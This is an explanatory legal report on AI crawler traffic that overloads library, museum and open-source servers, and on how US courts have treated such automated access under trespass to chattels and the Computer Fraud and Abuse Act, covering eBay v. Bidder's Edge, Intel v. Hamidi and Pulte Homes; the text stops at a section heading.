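# Legal remedies against AI crawlers that overload servers, and how courts have treated automated access

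## How AI crawlers load servers, and which laws site owners invoke

A crawler, or bot, is a program that requests web pages automatically and follows their links to find more pages. The first crawlers, in the early 1990s, were used to measure the web and index it for search. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now also run crawlers, or buy data from suppliers that do, because a large language model learns from far more text than people could collect by hand. This automated copying is usually called scraping, and most of it passes unnoticed. But from 2024 on, libraries, museums and open-source software projects began to report crawler traffic heavy enough to slow or stop their sites. This is a denial of service in the plain sense, whether or not anyone intended it, because the traffic uses up a service's capacity and its users cannot get in.

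The United States has no comprehensive statute on scraping, according to a May 2026 overview by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Site owners rely instead on older rules about trespass, computer misuse, contract and digital locks, many of which courts first applied to websites in disputes unrelated to AI. Whether those rules apply to an overload depends on the facts of the overload, including how it happens.

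### What a request costs the server

A server that receives a request has to find or build the page and then send it. Large sites reduce this work by keeping copies of popular pages, a cache, in data centres close to their readers. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes how this works at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The first request for an article goes to a core data centre, and the regional centre nearest the reader keeps a copy for later readers in the region. If nobody has requested the article in a while, the next request has to go to the core data centre again. Engineers call this a "cache miss", a term used in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* by Cloudflare, a company that runs caches and bot filters for other people's sites.

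Human readers mostly request the same few subjects, so the cache can answer most of their requests. Crawlers read in bulk and request obscure pages too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, argue that AI crawlers' requests are so varied and so rarely repeated that they make caches less effective and push more work onto the servers behind them. This also harms human visitors who never open the obscure pages.

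Some pages are poor candidates for a cache because the server builds them on request. Search results are the main example. A library catalogue lets users narrow a search with filters, which librarians call facets, such as date, language and place of publication. Twenty facets that can each be on or off give 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a crawler that follows every link may try many of them. Sites that host software code have a similar problem with project histories, which have a page for every past change. Mueller and her co-authors found crawlers in Wikimedia's code-review system and bug tracker as well as its encyclopaedias. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many open-source projects, including the code host SourceHut, as struggling under the same kind of traffic.

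Bot traffic can also arrive in sudden bursts. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Michael Weinberg's 2025 study for the GLAM-E Lab, which works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums, includes one institution's chart of its server load over an hour. The server was using less than 25% of its processor until shortly before 12:20, when a swarm of bots pushed it to 100%. Staff rebooted it, but the bots were still there when it came back at about 12:37, and usage immediately returned to 100%. The bots had gone by 12:55. Another collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but about once a month that rose to around 10,000.

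Crawler traffic does its harm when it pushes a server past the load it can handle. A server that goes from 20% to 40% of capacity for a few hours serves its readers as well as before, but the same extra traffic on a busier day could take it down. The harm from one crawler therefore depends partly on what else the server is handling. One of Weinberg's respondents was visited by AI scrapers and search crawlers at the same time and could not say which had caused the failure. Such uncertainty makes it hard to prove in court that a particular defendant did the damage.

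### Training, search and fetching on request

Cloudflare sorts the AI crawler traffic it sees by purpose, as training, search, user action or undeclared. A training crawler gathers material for building a model and may try to download a whole site at once. A search crawler builds an index for an AI search tool. User action traffic occurs when someone asks a chatbot a question and the system opens a page to answer it. In that case it is less clear whether the company or its customer is visiting the site, and the law on access may depend on which it is.

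Training still accounts for the largest share of requests from verified AI crawlers, at 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public traffic data. Search and user action together made up 11.92%, up from 3.14% a year earlier. These figures leave out bots that pass themselves off as ordinary browsers. The categories can also overlap, since Google's crawler collects pages for both search and training. According to Search Engine Journal, that crawler made 4.5% of all requests for web pages across Cloudflare's customers in 2025, slightly more than all other AI bots combined. An owner who blocks it to stay out of the training data risks disappearing from Google's search results.

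Site owners use a file called robots.txt to state which pages each named crawler may request. The file cannot block requests, and a crawler's operator decides whether to program it to read the file and comply. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one site's server logs, cites controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues in which compliance depended on the bot and on the instruction. Almost all the institutions that spoke to Weinberg had tried editing the file, but none had found that it helped significantly.

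The file also works only on crawlers that identify themselves, which software usually does by sending the server a short text called the user agent string. *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (Petrosyan, 2026) gives these strings for the main AI crawlers, along with their official network addresses, so a site owner can check whether a visitor using a known bot's string really comes from the company that runs the bot. This check does not detect a bot that uses Chrome's string instead.

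### Overloads on record

Mueller and her co-authors reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that reach the core data centres. If the two percentages cover the same traffic, a bot's page view produced roughly three and a half times as much resource-intensive traffic as a person's. The engineers identified the bots by their behaviour after noticing that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic ran the JavaScript code in the pages as a browser would.

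The same post describes a slowdown to which crawlers contributed indirectly. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan on Wikimedia's servers. For about an hour, some of the foundation's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Human viewers caused the spike, but Wikimedia had less spare capacity to absorb it because the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely due to scrapers. Losing spare capacity is a real harm, but it is harder to prove in court than an outage.

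HaeB, an editor at Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*, challenged the foundation's account. There had been no public bulk download of Wikimedia's images for more than a decade, HaeB pointed out, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had no considerate way to get it. Mueller replied that crawlers were also scraping material the foundation offered in bulk. Both points seem fair, and a defendant would certainly raise the first.

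In Weinberg's April 2025 survey, 39 of the 43 institutions that answered had seen traffic rise. Of those 39, 27 attributed the rise to bots and another seven thought bots might have contributed. Weinberg warns that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to reply, and that attributing traffic is "more art than science", so the survey can't give a rate for the whole sector. It does show that the early reports were not isolated, and that few institutions had been counting bots before a failure prompted them to check. One institution counted a million visits in March 2025, but only 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots.

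The best-documented case is the library catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) dates the trouble to 2 December 2024, when staff and students began to get a message that the site was under heavy load. The logs showed 500 or more simultaneous searches, when a busy day might bring 100. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025), written by the library's engineers, reports that the catalogue received 648,861 requests from 22,861 addresses on 4 December. That is an average of 28 per address over the whole day, which would look normal coming from one reader. Many of the addresses belonged to home internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast. The engineers suspect a residential proxy network, which routes its customers' traffic through large numbers of private connections.

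The bots were recognizable by their searches. The catalogue received 15 searches for "Finnish" and "music" in all of November and 11,329 on 4 December. On that day, 140,104 requests used 15 or more facets, where a person might use half a dozen. Such searches are slow to run, and the delays led to longer queues and repeated attempts, which slowed the server further. On 5 December the engineers began to ban addresses that sent too many facets, and weekly requests fell from about 3.6 million to about 673,000. The crawlers came back within weeks, using fewer facets and more addresses. The library then licensed a commercial firewall for a year and later added a browser check. Panitch reports that the first response alone took seven or more people almost a week, and that the catalogue never went down entirely.

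In February 2025, bots scraping the image collections of Discover Life, a biodiversity database, slowed it to a halt and temporarily shut researchers out, according to *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping*, a January 2026 post by the non-profit Authors Alliance. *AI Bot traffic* (Mulvany, March 2025) quoted a colleague of Mulvany's at the medical publisher BMJ who had counted over 100 million bot requests in three weeks from data centres in Hong Kong and Singapore, an average of about 55 a second. The requests were overloading BMJ's servers.

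Automated traffic has grown since. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, reports that bots of all kinds made 35.49% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. Because this figure is an average across many sites, it doesn't show how many of them slowed down. The institutions' own logs are better evidence of that.

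### Attack or side effect

Weinberg's respondents repeatedly compared the crawlers to a conventional denial-of-service attack, which aims to knock a site offline, but most of what they described suggests that the crawlers had no such purpose. "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," one said. Weinberg attributes the disruption to "indifference, not malice", since the bots collect the data they were sent for and leave. Bridget Almas, who raised one of the first public alarms in November 2024 on a forum for library technologists, had noticed that the traffic eased when a site went down, which is not what an attacker would want, and that the bots did not try to break in. Carelessness could explain much of the disruption. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a July 2025 presentation, say that big companies do not always know what traffic they send, and that several teams in one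 company may take the same data. Bilder (2025), in *Bots Behaving Badly*, likewise doubts that AI companies are deliberately behind the surge in badly behaved bots as a matter of policy.

When UNC's engineers blocked any address that made 80 requests in five minutes, and later 60, new bots returned at slightly slower rates. When they briefly blocked all of China, the traffic moved to Brazil almost at once. An operator who keeps evading blocks very probably knows that the site's owner objects, and perhaps that the site is struggling, without wanting it to fail. The engineers write that the timing strongly suggests a connection with AI training, but that they cannot attribute the traffic to any organisation or purpose.

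A crawler operator's intent often matters in law, although a campus security specialist's remark that "authorial intent does not matter" is true for keeping a catalogue running. The operator nearly always means to send the requests, but may not know that the owner has refused permission, and may intend the slowdown, foresee it, or give it no thought. Intending to send the requests is generally enough for trespass. The US computer-misuse statute treats intended damage differently from damage that someone caused recklessly or merely caused, and a criminal prosecutor usually must prove more about the defendant's state of mind than a civil plaintiff does.

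### The claims owners bring

Trespass to chattels is the oldest of the claims and the closest fit to an overload. It is a civil wrong that consists of intentional, unauthorised interference with someone's movable property, which includes servers. In California, where many technology companies are based, the owner must also show server impairment, meaning a measurable loss in the machine's condition or usefulness.

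The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and state laws such as California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) prohibit computer misuse and allow both civil suits and prosecutions. Much of the litigation concerns unauthorised access, meaning entry to a system without the permission the statute requires, and courts disagree about what that could mean for a page that anyone can open. The CFAA also covers damage, which it defines as impaired integrity or availability of data or systems, and distinguishes it from loss, the cost to the victim. At UNC, the failed searches would be evidence of damage, and the week of staff time would be evidence of loss.

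A contract claim rests on the site's terms of use. Courts generally enforce terms that a visitor had to click to accept. Browsewrap terms, which are meant to bind anyone who uses the site, are much harder to enforce, and Ropes & Gray advise that an owner relying on them must show that the visitor knew of the terms or had fair notice. The Copyright Act may also preempt, or displace, contract and other state-law claims.

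Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Owners have invoked it against scrapers that defeat bot filters, and in one case against a company that ignored robots.txt. Authors Alliance objects to this use of Section 1201 because it does not require any harm to a server. The group would leave scraping to tort and contract claims "grounded in demonstrable actual harm", and cites UNC and Discover Life as examples of such harm. It fears that large platforms will otherwise use copyright law to restrict access to material they do not own.

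That requirement seems right in principle for overloads, but in practice it is a heavy burden for the institutions least able to meet it. Small collections often keep no record of bot traffic until something breaks, and an owner who cannot identify a crawler's operator has nobody to sue. Few of Weinberg's respondents thought the law would solve their problems.

### What a ruling at each stage can settle

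Most rulings on automated access come early in a lawsuit, and how much a ruling proves depends on how early it came. Suppose a library in UNC's position had identified the company behind the crawlers and sued it in an American court.

The company would probably first file a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer, arguing that the facts alleged, even if true, break no law. At this stage, the judge assumes the library's account of the outage is true and does not examine the server logs. If the library wins, its legal theory can go forward, but the court has not yet found that the crawlers slowed anything. If the library loses, the ruling may settle a point of law, although judges often let a plaintiff amend the complaint and try again.

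The library might also ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order keeping the crawlers away until trial. Here the judge does look at evidence, usually sworn statements and whatever records are ready. The judge considers who seems likely to win, whether the library would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not repair, how the order would burden the company, and the public interest. Because the ruling is a forecast based on partial information, the same judge can reach the opposite conclusion a year later.

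After the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, either can ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial that the judge may grant only if the evidence leaves no dispute over facts that matter to the case. At this stage the library would need its logs, its staff records, and a way to link the failed searches to this company's requests rather than someone else's. A plaintiff who loses here may only have lacked proof, so a later plaintiff with better records could win on the same claim.

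If a real dispute of fact remains, it goes to trial, but few scraping cases have got that far. Appeals can follow any of these stages. A court reviewing a preliminary injunction still has only the early evidence, so its view of who is likely to win remains a prediction, although its statements about the law will guide lower courts.

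## eBay v. Bidder's Edge and Intel v. Hamidi: when using a server is a trespass

Trespass to chattels covers interference with personal property that is less serious than conversion, for which the wrongdoer must pay the property's full value. William Prosser, whose textbook American courts still quote on the subject, called it the "little brother of conversion". The claim dates back about four hundred years, to English cases about people who chased other people's animals. American judges began applying it to computers in the 1990s, and two California cases decided three years apart, eBay v. Bidder's Edge and Intel v. Hamidi, largely determine when it can be used against a crawler.

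### What the owner has to prove

In California the owner must show that the defendant intentionally interfered, without permission, with property in the owner's possession, and that the interference caused injury. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), an early case about machines, an automatic dialling program searched a telephone company's system for authorisation codes. The program overburdened the system and some subscribers could not get a line, which the state Court of Appeal accepted as injury. The court also accepted that electronic signals are tangible enough to support the claim.

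Most website cases depend on whether the owner can show injury. Courts usually start from section 218 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that is not a statute but that judges find persuasive. Under that section, interfering with a chattel, or piece of movable property, is actionable if it dispossesses the owner, impairs the chattel's condition, quality or value, deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time, or harms a person or another thing in which the owner has a legal interest. A stranger who sits in someone's car without harming it is therefore not liable, although a stranger who walks across someone's field is liable even if the field is undamaged. The Restatement explains this difference on the ground that the owner of a chattel may use reasonable force to protect it and so does not need to sue over harmless interference. The closest equivalent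 to reasonable force for a server is a filter or a list of blocked addresses, but a crawler can defeat both by repeatedly changing its address.

### From spam to auction listings

The line of cases on unwanted internet traffic begins with *CompuServe Incorporated v. Cyber Promotions, Inc.* (Graham, 1997). A federal judge in Ohio granted a preliminary injunction to CompuServe, an online service whose subscribers were receiving bulk email advertisements. CompuServe had told the advertiser to stop and had installed filters, which the advertiser evaded by falsifying the origin of its messages. This added to the load on CompuServe's machines, which had to store undeliverable mail and try to return it to addresses that did not exist.

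Graham reasoned that CompuServe's equipment was valuable to it only for what it could do for subscribers, so spam that used up disk space and processing power lowered that value even though it broke nothing. He also counted as harm the goodwill CompuServe lost when subscribers complained or left, though other judges and scholars have since questioned that reasoning. He thought an owner should try reasonable technical measures before suing, and most of the institutions that have reported trouble with crawlers have tried them.

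Three years later eBay used the same theory against a crawler. Bidder's Edge ran a website where shoppers could search many online auctions, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In 1999 eBay let it crawl for 90 days while the two negotiated a licence. The talks failed because eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a shopper ran a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the listings repeatedly and keep its own copy, which was faster for its users but put more load on eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge stopped crawling, then resumed that November after learning that competitors were carrying eBay's listings. eBay blocked 169 network addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which pass on requests under their own addresses.

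Bidder's Edge's crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, a little more than one a second. eBay estimated that this was up to 1.53% of the requests it received and 1.10% of the data it sent out, while Bidder's Edge estimated no more than 1.11% and 0.70%. Nobody attributed an outage to the crawler. The UNC library catalogue received more than six times as many requests on 4 December 2024 as the crawler sent eBay in a day.

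In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), District Judge Whyte granted a preliminary injunction, though he did not accept the arguments eBay pressed hardest. eBay valued its loss over ten months at between $45,323 and $61,804 by assigning Bidder's Edge a proportionate share of the cost of running eBay's whole system. Whyte objected that eBay had not shown it spent anything extra because of the crawler. A library that calculated its loss as the bots' share of its hosting bill would face the same objection. eBay also compared the requests to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check its prices. Whyte replied that these robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and that the other customers would not see them.

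The judge was persuaded by the risk that, if Bidder's Edge could crawl unchecked, other auction aggregators would do the same until eBay's system slowed, failed or lost data. The resulting loss of customers and goodwill would be hard to value, so damages paid later could not repair it. Three expert declarations supported this forecast, as did the fact that Bidder's Edge had itself resumed crawling because others were doing it.

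Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a public website. Whyte answered that eBay's servers are private property, which eBay lets the public use on conditions, and that eBay had refused Bidder's Edge access in its robots.txt file, by letter and by blocking it. It was unclear whether Bidder's Edge had ever agreed to eBay's user agreement, but the refusal was effective without a contract. This helps owners whose browsewrap terms might not bind anyone.

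The judge in eBay treated injury more loosely. He wrote that Bidder's Edge had deprived eBay of the use of part of its server capacity, however small, and that "the law recognizes no such right to use another's personal property." Taken alone, that sentence would make every unwelcome request a trespass.

Bidder's Edge also argued that the Copyright Act preempted eBay's trespass claim. Whyte held that it did not, because the right to keep others off a physical machine is not among the rights copyright confers. Two months earlier, another federal court in California had dismissed a similar trespass claim as preempted in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*.

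The order barred Bidder's Edge from copying eBay's auction database by automated means until trial, and required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the injunction proved wrong. Judge Whyte based it on predictions that eBay would probably win and that other companies would start crawling the site too if Bidder's Edge was allowed to continue. Under the test he applied, a plaintiff who was likely to win had to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that such harm is likely, so a site owner who argues that other crawlers will follow now needs stronger evidence that they will.

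### Six mailings to Intel's staff

The leading California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a state Supreme Court decision about email rather than crawling. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 employee addresses, criticising how the company treated its staff. He did not breach any security, and he removed recipients from his list if they asked. When Intel tried to block the messages, he sent them from different computers. The company demanded in writing in March 1998 that he stop, but he sent another mailing that September.

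Intel sued for trespass to chattels, dropped its claim for damages, and won a permanent injunction on summary judgment. The California Court of Appeal affirmed, but the state Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three because Intel had no evidence that the messages had damaged its computers, slowed them down or made them more expensive to run.

The majority in Intel v. Hamidi held that an electronic communication is not a trespass to chattels in California if it "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning". An owner who claims loss of use must have lost it for long enough that the loss can be estimated. Hamidi's messages had temporarily used some of Intel's processors and storage, but this was not enough without "some measurable loss". Justice Kennard, concurring, described the requirement as damage or a significant impairment of the equipment's usefulness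 or availability. Crawling that keeps readers out of an online catalogue for hours would very probably meet this requirement, but crawling that only makes a server work a little harder would not.

Intel also had evidence that employees lost time reading the messages and managers lost time discussing them. The majority attributed this harm to the messages' content and added that employees are not chattels. Technical staff had also spent time trying to block the mailings, but the majority agreed with the dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal that it is "circular" to prove an injury by the effort spent preventing it, since any plaintiff could then create an injury by taking precautions.

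The point about precautions is important for crawler cases because staff time is often the best-documented loss. Under this rule, the week that seven or more people at UNC spent on the first response would not by itself establish a trespass, though the failed searches could. The court objected to a claim that rested solely on preventive steps. An owner who has proved that a server slowed down might still recover the cost of restoring it, as a consequence of the injury, but the court did not have to decide that.

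Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for several industry groups, had urged the court to treat servers like land, so that any unauthorised entry would be a trespass, however harmless. He expected owners to keep admitting most traffic, because they benefit from it, and to negotiate over the rest. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, replied that under that rule internet users would need advance permission from the owner of every server their messages might pass through. The majority declined to create a "rigid property rule" while the consequences were so uncertain, and noted that the legislature could regulate contact of the kind eBay had complained about.

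Justice Brown, dissenting, thought the injury requirement limited an owner's damages, not a court's power to grant an injunction. She also thought Intel had been injured, because deleting 200,000 unwanted emails at six seconds each would take about 333 hours. She and Justice Mosk, whose dissent Chief Justice George joined, objected that the majority's rule penalised Intel for buying enough capacity, since a company with weaker servers would have had a claim when they crashed. Mosk added that senders could not know in advance whether their messages would cause a failure.

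These objections apply with more force to crawlers than they did to Hamidi. The same traffic could be a tort against a small archive that it knocks offline but not against the Wikimedia Foundation, which has paid for the capacity to absorb it. This gives owners an odd incentive not to add capacity. But the tort protects the use of property, not the mere right to exclude others from it, and the majority was unwilling to change that purpose to remove the incentive.

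*Hamidi* came up on summary judgment, and the justices decided a point of law that binds California's lower courts. Manella, a presiding justice of the state Court of Appeal, later took the injury requirement from *Hamidi*. Federal judges applying California law also follow it, but courts in other states need not. Brown cited a 1991 decision of North Carolina's Court of Appeals, *Hawkins v. Hawkins*, as requiring no damage for a trespass to chattels. *Hawkins* predates the disputes over web crawlers, but a North Carolina institution such as UNC would want to test it in court.

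### Many small loads added together

The Supreme Court of California reinterpreted *eBay* rather than rejecting it. The majority thought Whyte's remark that nobody has a right to use another's property was not his complete view, and that standing alone it would misstate California law. They read the injunction as depending on what he wrote next, that if many others copied the crawler, they would probably impair eBay's system. The majority criticised a later federal ruling, *Oyster Software v. Forms Processing* (2001), for taking *eBay* to mean that mere use is enough for trespass.

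An owner in California can no longer win just by proving that a crawler used 1.5% of a server, but can still argue that the crawler and its likely imitators threaten to overwhelm it. The *Hamidi* majority referred throughout to "actual or threatened" harm, and described two other crawler cases in the same terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2000), the plaintiff could not measure the load, but the court accepted an officer's sworn belief that every similar business would copy the defendant if it won. In an August 2000 ruling in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, the judge found that the defendant's use was very small and that there was no prospect of many imitators, and the trespass claim failed. Intel lost partly because it had not shown that anyone was likely to imitate Hamidi.

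Imitators can matter because their loads add up. If each crawler adds 1.5% to a site's existing traffic, twenty add 30%. A server that was using half its capacity would then use 65%, and readers would notice nothing, but one that was already at 80% would be over its limit. The owner therefore has to prove how much spare capacity the server had as well as how many crawlers are coming.

Whyte could say in 2000 that a ruling for Bidder's Edge would encourage others to crawl eBay. Server owners now have better evidence of this risk, because many others are already crawling. But that also weakens the argument, since an AI company can reply that the others will continue whether or not the court stops it. An owner's best answer is to show that the defendant's traffic is a substantial part of the total, or that other operators are waiting to see whether the court allows it. Brown noticed a further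 weakness in a footnote to her dissent, which is that enough people copying Hamidi would have impaired Intel's system too. Almost any use of a server is harmful if enough people do it, so the outcome depends on a judge's estimate of how many will.

Threatened harm can support an injunction but not damages, which compensate for injury that has already occurred. If twenty crawlers together stop a server that could have handled any one of them, the owner still has to link the defendant to the failure. Neither *eBay* nor *Hamidi* provides a rule for dividing responsibility for such an outage, because neither case involved one. Plaintiffs have learned from these cases to plead expressly that their servers were impaired, as X Corp. did in the suit covered by internetcases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case*.

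### The server, the copy and the website

All of this assumes that the chattel is the server. In *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Wallace, considered whether it could be something else. A Google app for Android phones opened web pages with a strip along the bottom offering related pages. If the user expanded the strip, banners for other sites covered up to 80% of the screen, and on Best Carpet Values' site these sometimes included its competitors. The company and another website owner sued for trespass to chattels. They expressly alleged that Google had not trespassed on their web servers, and instead claimed as their property the copy of each site that appeared on the user's phone.

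To decide whether such a copy is property, the court used a test from its decision in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), which held that a domain name can be property. The owner's interest must be precisely definable, the owner must be able to possess or control the thing exclusively, and the claim to that exclusivity must be legitimate. A domain name meets the test because its registrant alone decides where it leads. A page on someone's phone meets none of the requirements, because it looks different on different devices, the user decides what to do with it, and it exists only because the user asked for it. The court ordered the case dismissed.

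The reasoning probably covers the copies that a crawler takes for AI training. Those copies sit on the machines of the crawler's operator, outside the original site's control, and copyright law usually governs what happens to them there. A site owner complaining of an overload should therefore sue over the server and be ready to show a right to possess it, which may be difficult for the many sites that rent space on someone else's server.

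Because the appeal came from a motion to dismiss, the judges answered only questions of law. They did not decide whether "functional harm or disruption" to a website can be a trespass without physical harm, or whether the Copyright Act preempts this kind of trespass claim. They did hold that the Act preempted the plaintiffs' separate claim for unjust enrichment. A state court could also disagree with them about trespass, because a federal court deciding a point of California law is predicting what California's own judges would decide.

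### Atkinson's case for a right to exclude

Atkinson (2025, revised January 2026), in *In the Mood to Exclude*, argues that website owners should not have to prove harm to a server. He thinks courts have confused a website with its content. Copying an article leaves the original in place, so judges see no injury unless the server is harmed. But he argues that the website as a whole is a single asset that only one person can control at a time, with its domain name as its boundary. *Kremen* already treats domain names as property. Most owners rent their servers, but he thinks they should still have the right to keep strangers out, as tenants of flats do.

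Atkinson bases his argument for injury on the word "value" in section 218. According to a comment in the Restatement, meddling with a thing may lower its value to its owner without changing its physical condition. Atkinson argues that AI companies do this when they take a site's content and use it to answer readers' questions, because the readers then stop visiting and the site loses advertising, subscriptions or donations. He would treat a crawler as a trespasser only if the owner had put up an adequate technical barrier, such as Cloudflare's bot filter, and the crawler had deliberately got past it. He compares this to someone returning in disguise to search a backpack after its owner has told them to leave it alone.

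This would help many sites that *Hamidi* leaves without a remedy, including those with enough capacity to stay online. It also treats the evasion of blocks as the wrong, as many owners do. Few plaintiffs have tried a similar claim. Atkinson reports finding no trespass to chattels among the initial claims in more than 80 lawsuits against AI companies, but missed at least one, which Reddit had pleaded against Anthropic in June 2025.

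*Hamidi* is still a serious obstacle. Atkinson says the court looked only for harm to Intel's computers because nobody had argued that the website was a separate chattel, which is a fair account of the parties' arguments. But the majority did consider loss of value. Brown, who dissented, relied on the same Restatement comment and its example of a toothbrush that is worthless to its owner once a stranger has used it. The majority required an injury to the owner's interest in the chattel itself, and doubted that lost goodwill qualified even when spam had caused it by clogging a mail system. Losing readers because a chatbot has answered their question is less directly connected to the chattel than CompuServe's loss of subscribers was. Atkinson's right to exclude without proof of impairment is also close to the rule Epstein proposed, although it is narrower because it requires a technical barrier.

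*Best Carpet Values* is less damaging to the argument. An owner controls a live website in a way that nobody controls a page on a stranger's phone, so the website is more likely to pass the *Kremen* test, and the question about functional harm remains open. But Wallace described *Kremen* as a decision about a domain name and "not the website itself", a distinction Atkinson needs to remove. If only the domain name is property, it is hard to see what the crawler has done to it, since the registrant still owns the name and decides where it leads.

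Causation is also a problem. The loss Atkinson describes comes from what an AI company does with the text, and the site would lose the same readers if the company had obtained that text from a licensed archive or a supplier's old copy. A claim based on use of the text is close to a copyright claim, and so at risk of preemption. Whyte held that eBay's claim was not preempted because it concerned access to the machines, not what Bidder's Edge did with the listings afterwards. A claim for readers lost to AI answers would be much harder to defend against preemption than a claim for a catalogue that stopped working.

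## Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union: when flooding a system breaks computer-misuse law

Trespass to chattels is a state-law claim, so an owner's chances vary by state. Section 1030(a)(5) of the CFAA applies nationwide and is the closest thing in federal law to a ban on denial of service. The leading civil case on overload under that section is *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a trade union could be liable for flooding a home builder with phone calls and emails.

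### Three ways to break section 1030(a)(5)

Subsection (a)(5) of 18 U.S.C. § 1030 contains three offences, and a victim of any of them may also be able to sue.

| Clause | What the defendant does | State of mind about the damage | Unauthorised access required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A), the transmission clause | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intends to cause damage without authorisation | No |
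| (B) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer | Causes damage recklessly | Yes |
| (C) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer | None required, but the access must cause both damage and loss | Yes |

The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every public web server.

Judge Beetlestone of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania traced the history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's intent requirements in *QVC, Inc. v. Resultly, LLC* (2015), a case about a shopping crawler. The 1986 version required intentional access, but courts were unsure whether the defendant also had to intend the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decided that intending the access was enough. Morris was a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and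 crashed machines he had not meant to harm. Congress amended the law in 1996 so that outsiders who break into a computer are liable for any damage that results, while insiders with permission to use it are liable only for damage they intend. The operator of a crawler on a public website fits neither description well, having not broken in but having no relationship with the owner either.

The statute counts "any impairment" to integrity or availability as damage, so a site that readers cannot open is damaged even if every file on it is intact. Loss covers any reasonable cost to a victim, including responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost because service stopped.

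A private plaintiff must also show one of five listed harms. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the others include interference with medical care and a threat to public health or safety. Plaintiffs who rely on the $5,000 loss can recover only economic damages. All private plaintiffs must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

An overload can quickly cause $5,000 in losses, the CFAA's threshold. If the seven people at UNC who worked on the first response spent 40 hours each, their 280 hours would pass it at about $18 an hour. Under *Hamidi*, that time could not by itself prove a trespass, but the CFAA expressly counts the cost of responding. Smaller institutions may struggle to reach the threshold, because only the federal government can add up losses from a related course of conduct on other computers. Five archives that each lost $1,000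 to the same crawler on their own servers probably could not combine their losses to meet it.

The plaintiff also has to specify the harm. Proskauer's *CFAA and Breach of Contract Claims Dismissed in Website Data Scraping Suit* (2018) describes an Illinois case in which a machinery dealer accused a competitor of scraping its sales listings. The judge dismissed the CFAA claim but allowed the dealer to amend it, partly because the dealer had not specified any damage or loss.

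### The union's calls and emails

Pulte Homes dismissed a construction worker, Roberto Baltierra, in September 2009. The Laborers' International Union of North America claimed that the company had fired him for wearing a union T-shirt, and within days it began a campaign against Pulte. According to Pulte, the union hired an auto-dialling service and urged its members to call the company's sales offices and email three Pulte executives through the union's server. Thousands of calls and emails followed. The calls clogged voicemail and kept customers from reaching the sales offices. Pulte's system limited the number of emails in an inbox, so the messages overloaded it and staff could not access their business email or write to customers.

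Pulte's general counsel asked the union to stop, and the company sued less than 48 hours later. The trial judge dismissed its CFAA claims. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit revived the claim under the transmission clause but not the claims under clauses (B) and (C).

Judge Cook's opinion first considered whether Pulte had alleged damage. She took the ordinary meanings of "impairment", "integrity" and "availability" from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and concluded that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound system or reduces the plaintiff's ability to use it. Pulte met this test by alleging that at least some calls and emails had failed to get through. Cook contrasted this with a Minnesota case, *Czech v. Wall Street on Demand* (2009), in which a woman complained of unwanted text messages but did not allege that they had stopped any other call or text. She also cited trial courts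 that had counted error messages, slow processing and slowdowns caused by bulk email as damage.

On this reading a site does not have to go down completely, so failed searches like those at UNC would very likely count as damage, but copying alone would not. In the Seventh Circuit's *Fidlar Technologies v. LPS Real Estate Data Solutions, Inc.* (2016), a data company had subscribed to the land records of 82 counties and used its own program to download them in bulk for about two years. The program did not disrupt the service for anyone else or change any data. The appeals court upheld summary judgment for the data company, agreeing that there was no damage under the transmission clause.

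### How the court inferred intent

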